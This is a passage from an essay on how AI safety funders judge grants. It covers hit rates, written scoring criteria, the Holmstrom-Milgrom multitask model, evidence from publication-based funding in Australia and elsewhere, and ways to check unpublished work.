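### When a lower hit rate is better

None of these reviews establishes what share of grants should succeed. IARPA's former director wanted about half to succeed. Some safety funders would accept far fewer successes because they expect heavy-tailed returns, meaning that a few projects account for most of the total value. They call this approach hits-based giving.

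Suppose two funds each make 20 grants of the same size. The cautious fund backs solid projects and the bold fund backs long shots. The values are in arbitrary units.

| | Cautious fund | Bold fund |
|---|---|---|
| Grants that achieve nothing | 6 | 16 |
| Ordinary successes | 14, worth 3 each | 3, worth 5 each |
| Huge successes | 0 | 1, worth 100 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 20% |
| Total value | 42 | 115 |

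The bold fund creates almost three times as much value as the cautious fund with less than a third of the hit rate, but a single grant accounts for 87 percent of its total. Without that grant, the bold fund's total would be 15, far below the cautious fund's. The bold fund comes out ahead only if that grant is worth more than 27, which is nine times the value of an ordinary success at the cautious fund.

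Luck makes such a fund hard to judge from its record. If each of its grants has a 5 percent chance of a huge success, the chance that a set of 20 contains none is:

**0.95²⁰ = 0.36**

Even if a fund chose its grants well, a reviewer would therefore see only failures and small successes more than a third of the time. The fund would have to make 59 grants before the chance of having no huge success fell below 5 percent.

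Sempere's review has the same problem. If one of the 23 grants was a huge success, and it was equally likely to be any of them, there is a 26 percent chance that it was among the six he couldn't assess. His scale also wouldn't have shown how big the success was, because "more successful than expected" covers both a grant that did slightly better than planned and one that transformed the field.

The argument for hits also gives funders a convenient excuse, because a fund with nothing to show can always say that its big success hasn't happened yet. One commenter on *Review of past grants* wrote that hits-based giving makes sense only if the funder occasionally gets a hit. The commenter also suggested that funders label their long shots in advance, so that nobody can later reclassify a failed ordinary grant as a long shot. This would take funders almost no effort.

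### Whether funders should score applications in writing

Some critics think problems start before a grant is made, because safety funders have no written scoring system. One of these critics used to run competitions for public homelessness funding, in which a housing program could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Applicants knew the rules beforehand and saw everyone's scores afterwards.

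He later ran an AI policy group that several safety funders turned down, so he has a grievance as well as relevant experience. When Open Philanthropy rejected the group, it praised the group's policy ideas but questioned its political skill, without saying how it had measured either. He argues that funders without written criteria can drift towards what feels familiar, which he thinks is academic research. Applicants also can't tell what to improve.

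Funders do record some of how they assess grants. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations for its AI governance grants, including the applicant's track record and awareness of risks, but said that it weighed them as a whole. Townsend saw a standard form that Longview staff fill in when they investigate a grant. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers scored applications from −5 to +5, and the fund approved those whose average passed a threshold, at one point 2.9. The critic replies that a single overall score records a manager's opinion but not the reasons for it.

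Grantmakers have also defended using judgment. One said that his fund deliberately employed people with different principles, so it had no common criteria to publish. Another had once suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms", or millionths of the chance of a catastrophe, they remove per dollar. He later concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best guess. A third worried that if advocacy groups were scored on their meetings with Congress, they would hold hundreds of pointless ones. The critic would add points for the quality of the meetings and let funders overrule the total if they explained why.

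Written scores suit housing better than research, because people broadly agree on what a good shelter provides. Averaging scores can also work against long shots. Suppose the highest possible score is 5, and three managers each give a safe proposal 3 points but give a strange one 5, 5 and −2. If the threshold is 2.9, the safe proposal passes with an average of 3.0 and the strange one fails with 2.7. A funder looking for rare successes might reasonably prefer the strange one. The second MIRI grant would have had little chance if the reviewers' opinions had been averaged.

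A funder that rejects a points system can still write down, before it pays, what result would count as a failure, a success or a huge success. The Long-Term Future Fund published unusually long explanations for the grants Sempere reviewed, but he still found the reasoning behind some of the grants unclear and had to decide for himself what "as successful as expected" meant.

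## How rewarding visible output changes what researchers do

If a funder's written standard for success covers only part of what it wants, grantees may do more of that part and less of the rest. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. The TrojAI teams similarly tuned their detectors to each new round of tests, and an AI company can often raise its safety scores simply by building a more capable model.

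A research group's reward for visible output is usually its next grant. Whether pursuing that grant does harm depends on what the group would otherwise have done.

### Two tasks and one measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes when rewarding one kind of work reduces another. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills, but nobody can measure how well a teacher encourages curiosity, so teachers might neglect curiosity to concentrate on the tests.

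In a simple version of the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into a visible task, *t₁*, and a hidden one, *t₂*. The employer has only an imperfect measure of the visible task, and pays a reward of *α* for each unit of it:

**pay = fixed wage + α × (t₁ + luck)**

Effort costs the worker something, such as free time. *C₁₂* is how much a little more visible work raises the cost of doing extra hidden work. *C₂₂* is how quickly hidden work gets more costly as the worker does more of it. A worker who weighs the reward against these costs will respond as follows:

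**change in hidden work per extra unit of visible work = −C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂**

Because *C₂₂* is positive, the sign of *C₁₂* determines whether a stronger reward for visible work reduces or increases hidden work. If *C₁₂* is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and the reward draws effort away from hidden work. Tasks that compete for the same hours are usually substitutes. If *C₁₂* is negative, the tasks are complements, and the reward increases effort on both. For example, a programmer who has just written a paper about a software tool may find it easier to repair the tool.

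If luck plays no part in the measure, the best reward is:

**best α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)**

*B₁* is the value to the employer of a little more visible work, and *B₂* is the value of a little more hidden work. When setting the reward, the employer has to subtract the value of the hidden work it displaces from the value of the visible work it adds. If luck affects the measure and the worker dislikes risk, the best reward is closer to zero.

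Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a flat salary can be best even when the employer wants more of the visible work and can measure it perfectly. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. That assumption probably fits safety researchers better than most workers, since many of the researchers could earn more elsewhere.

### Ten days of work

Suppose a researcher has ten working days. A day of visible work, such as writing a paper, is worth 1 unit to her funder, while a day of hidden work, such as looking for errors in a test that several companies use, is worth 3. If nobody pressures her, she spends four days on the paper and six on the test.

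| Visible days | Hidden days | What the funder sees | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 22 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The funder then announces that it will renew the grants with the most visible work, so she spends all ten days on papers. The output the funder records rises from 4 to 10, while the total value of her work falls from 22 to 10.

Because she has only ten days, each extra day of visible work displaces a full day of hidden work. The ratio *C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂* is therefore 1, and the best reward is 1 − 3, or −2, so the funder would do better not to reward visible work. If she could work longer hours, some of the extra visible work would come out of her free time. A reward would then help if each extra visible day displaced less than a third of a hidden day.

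A low pass mark does much less damage than a ranking. If renewal required only 4 units of visible work, the researcher could divide her time as before. A pass mark of 8 would cut the total value to 14, and ranking her against other groups would push her towards 10 units of visible work.

### Payment per paper in Australia

In 1995, Australia's government added publications to the formula it used to distribute part of universities' research money. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, calculated that a refereed journal article earned a university A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002. The amount did not depend on the journal's quality. Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it.

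Butler sorted journals into quarters by how often researchers cited their papers. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, Australian universities' share of the world's papers rose by 28 percent in the most-cited quarter, 15 percent in the second and 55 percent in the third, and doubled in the least-cited quarter.

She also checked other explanations. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before. The formula did not apply to Australian hospitals, government laboratories or the national science agency CSIRO, and the trend in their output did not change in those years. This is good evidence that the formula led universities to publish more.

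Her more controversial claim was that the impact of Australian research had declined. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, she reported that Australia fell from sixth to tenth place in citation impact among 11 OECD countries between 1988 and 1993. Publications did not enter the formula until 1995, which makes it hard to attribute that fall to the formula.

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and reached the opposite conclusion, finding that Australia had increased both its share of papers and their quality. According to Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*, Butler replied that universities knew the policy was coming and had responded before it took effect, and she rejected the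 assumption that a paper in a low-impact journal must be poor. Universities began submitting lists of their publications in 1993, so some may well have reacted before 1995, but that can hardly explain a decline already under way by 1993.

Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, tried to reconcile the two sides and thought Butler's critics had somewhat overstated her claims. Some of the disagreement may come from what each side measured. Suppose Australian universities had started with 100 papers, with 40 in the most-cited quarter of journals and 30, 20 and 10 in the next three quarters. If each number grew at the rate Butler found, the total would reach about 137. The number in the top half of journals would rise from 70 to 86, but their share of the total would fall from 70 to 63 percent. One side could therefore cite the increase in papers in good journals while the other cited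 the lower average standard of journal.

*Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (Gareev and Peker, 2023) found that in Russian regions from 2009 to 2021, higher output per researcher went with a smaller share of papers in top journals, but also with more citations relative to the field. These are correlations, so they don't show what a funding rule would do. The Australian studies have a similar weakness. *Science of science* (2022) warns that studies of whole countries inevitably mix the effects of a policy with those of other changes.

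Australia's formula therefore likely produced more papers, with a disproportionate number going to less-cited journals. It is still unsettled whether the research got worse. Neither side measured how much time researchers took away from work that never becomes a paper, which is the loss the two-task model predicts.

Some evidence suggests that quantity and quality reinforce each other. *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) found that Italian scientists who published more also did better work than colleagues in the same disciplines. But a talented scientist with a large laboratory can produce more papers and better ones, so comparing different scientists doesn't show what one scientist gives up to write another paper.

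The wording of the rule also seems to matter. Norway gave publications different numbers of points to discourage easy ones. *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa, 2018) cites a study which found that Norwegian output then rose without a fall in impact or a shift to the lowest-impact journals. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (Van den Besselaar and Sandström, 2017) argues that the study's own evidence doesn't show that Norway did better than Australia. Indonesia's promotion guidelines encouraged academics to publish in international indexes but didn't distinguish between journal articles and conference papers. Academics there moved heavily into conference papers, which Purnell thinks were quicker and easier to publish. No other country in Southeast Asia had a comparable shift.

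### Longer horizons at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

Time pressure can also change which projects researchers choose. At the National Academies workshop, Jon Lorsch of the NIH said that scientists who might lose their funding in a year or two tend to do safer work that they know will produce papers.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied a funder that tries to avoid this. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints biomedical scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is fairly lenient at the first review. They compared changes in the HHMI investigators' output with changes among scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on ordinary NIH grants, which had shorter terms and more definite goals. They weighted this second group to resemble the HHMI investigators.

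"Incentives and Creativity: Evidence from the Academic Life Sciences" estimated that an appointment as a Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigator increased a scientist's publications by 39 percent, and their papers among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI investigators also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. These extra failures suggest that the investigators took more risks, since there would be little reason to expect them if HHMI had merely picked people who were about to do well.

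The study can't fully separate the effect of patience from HHMI's other advantages, such as money and prestige. HHMI may also have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. Its investigators still face a demanding review later, so the study supports postponing judgment, not abandoning it. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers have to believe nobody will punish them for failing in the short term.

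A safety funder can copy the longer terms, but the study measured success by papers and citations, so it provides evidence only about risky work that eventually becomes visible.

### Safety work that outsiders barely see

Negative results often take little effort to report and can save other groups from repeating a failed idea. But a researcher who spends two weeks explaining why a method didn't work would help her record more by using that time to try a variation that could get into a conference. A funder can change this by counting a clear account of a failure as a result. Government Executive reported that IARPA's former director, Jason Matheny, said his agency recorded its failures and was proud of those that came from ambition rather than mismanagement.

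Repairing an old test in a shared collection such as Inspect Evals also gives a researcher much less to show a funder than adding a new one. If the funder counts new tests, it will probably get a larger collection with more errors. *Science of science* points out that people who maintain infrastructure can have large indirect effects on research, because so many others depend on their work.

Advice to a government or company is often useful only if it stays private. An official may not ask for help again if the adviser announces it afterwards. A think tank whose funder counts policy citations therefore has a reason to publish another report instead of advising the official privately. A similar incentive may have influenced British universities, which submit selected work for a national assessment that affects their funding. According to research that Purnell cites, journal articles rose from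 57 percent of submissions in 2001 to 77 percent in 2014, while the combined share of reports, books and other types fell.

The worst case is a finding that someone could misuse, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, because publishing it may do harm. If publishing the details is worth −5 to the world and telling only the model's developer is worth 3, a funder that rewards publication encourages the choice that is worse by 8 units. It also puts more careful researchers at a disadvantage when they compete for grants. Sometimes a researcher can report that a weakness exists without describing the method, or wait to publish until the developer has fixed it, but some findings can't be published safely in any form.

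### MIRI's unpublished research

In November 2018 MIRI, the mathematical research group whose work Open Philanthropy had reviewed in 2016, announced that it would keep new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It feared that some ideas could help people build more powerful AI without making it safer. It also wanted its researchers to explore ideas without worrying whether they could publish them, and to spend less time writing for outsiders.

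In April 2020, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant to MIRI until then. That December, MIRI announced that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed, in that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI later moved mostly into public communication and policy.

The donors may still have been right to trust MIRI, since long shots usually fail and MIRI reported the failure itself when it could have kept quiet. At the National Academies workshop, Adam Russell said that agencies like DARPA aim for "intelligible failure", meaning that people understand why a program didn't work. But most of MIRI's work remained private, so other researchers could learn little about why it failed or which approaches to avoid. Outsiders also can't tell whether the secrecy kept anything dangerous from getting out.

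Open Philanthropy had some basis for its trust, because it had earlier obtained a very favorable review of logical induction, one of MIRI's results. But that result predated the new research. A good public record is a reason to fund unseen work for two or three years, but the reason weakens as the results age. After that, a funder should want someone it trusts to read at least part of the new work before it pays for more. An outside donor who can't arrange this has to rely on the group's character and earlier papers, and should probably give less.

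### The case for demanding visible work

When good groups keep their work private, weak groups are harder to spot. Suppose there are 100 safety groups, 80 good and 20 weak, and 18 of the weak ones have published nothing. If only 8 good groups have also published nothing, then 18 of the 26 groups without publications, or 69 percent, are weak, and a donor has good reason to avoid them. If 40 good groups keep their work private, the same 18 weak groups make up only 31 percent of those without publications, and the donor has much less reason to suspect any of them.

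If grantmakers have no visible work to judge, they may also fund their friends. In Italy, *concorso*, the word for an academic hiring competition, has come to suggest a rigged contest, according to Abramo and colleagues. Among 20,512 science professors there, they found that 5.9 percent had no publications in a major index from 2004 to 2010, and 2.6 percent had none in 2012–2016 either. Some of these professors may have been excellent teachers, but without a publication count, their universities could more easily have avoided asking what they contributed. AI safety is a small field in which funders and applicants often know each other, and a published paper gives an applicant without connections work to show funders.

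Published work is also often more valuable, because other people can use it and find mistakes in it. The earlier example assumed that a day of hidden work was worth three days of visible work. If it were worth only half a day of visible work, the researcher's original split would produce 7 units (4 + 6 × 0.5), and pressure to publish would raise that to 10. Funders rarely know the ratio, and researchers who prefer hidden work have a reason to overestimate it.

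### Ways to check hidden work

A funder could ask grantees to describe their hidden work, give them credit for it, and check a random sample of the claims. If the funder checks a share *q* of claims, false claims don't pay as long as:

**penalty × q > gain × (1 − q)**

If the funder checks one claim in five, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain to deter a false claim. For a false claim that wins a $300,000 renewal, that means over $1.2 million in lost future grants, which is more than most small groups could expect to receive. Checking half of the claims would lower the necessary penalty to just over $300,000. Such audits work best for facts, such as whether a programmer repaired the software or an official received the advice, and are much less useful for judging whether the advice was good.

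Judging research that a group keeps private takes confidential expert review. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, no outside expert assessed logical induction, partly because of confidentiality. A funder could avoid this gap by agreeing on terms with a few reviewers before the research starts. It could then publish how much they read and how they rated it, without revealing the findings. The reviewers should be free to say publicly that a group is withholding too much, much as METR is allowed to say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified.

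Reviewers who understand the work and don't depend on the same funder are hard to find. Experts from neighboring fields, such as computer security, would be more independent but might miss the point of unusual research. Their time is also expensive, so a funder might have to save expert review for larger grants.

Delayed assessment would help with risky projects and with novel papers, which other researchers are often slow to cite. *Science of science* describes evidence that countries may get the most from their research money by giving institutions plenty of stable funding and evaluating the results afterwards. A long delay is harder to justify in AI safety, because a five-year term would keep a weak group funded for all five years, and people who expect very powerful AI within two years will think the review comes too late to matter. One compromise is to fund a group for three years, check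 after the first year that it is still doing serious work, and judge the results only at the end. The group could also leave dated, sealed records of its findings with a third party, so that it can't later claim to have known something before it did.

Funders can also weaken the reward for visible work by asking each group for only its three best pieces, so that a fourth paper brings no advantage. Italy's national assessment asked for up to three pieces per professor over seven years, but it penalized universities that submitted too few. Abramo and colleagues suspected that some universities responded by adding unproductive professors' names to colleagues' papers. At several universities, professors who had started publishing again wrote an unusually large share of their papers only with colleagues from the same university. Those colleagues may have genuinely helped them, so this isn't proof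 of cheating. A safety funder could reduce the temptation by accepting an explained failure or a confidential piece of work as one of the three.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving tasks the employer can measure and tasks it can't to different workers. A safety funder could give a maintainer a fixed salary for several years and judge a separate research team partly by its papers. The maintainer would then have no reason to neglect repairs in order to publish. Separating the tasks is much harder with negative results, because the person who can best explain why a method failed is usually the one who hoped to publish a success.
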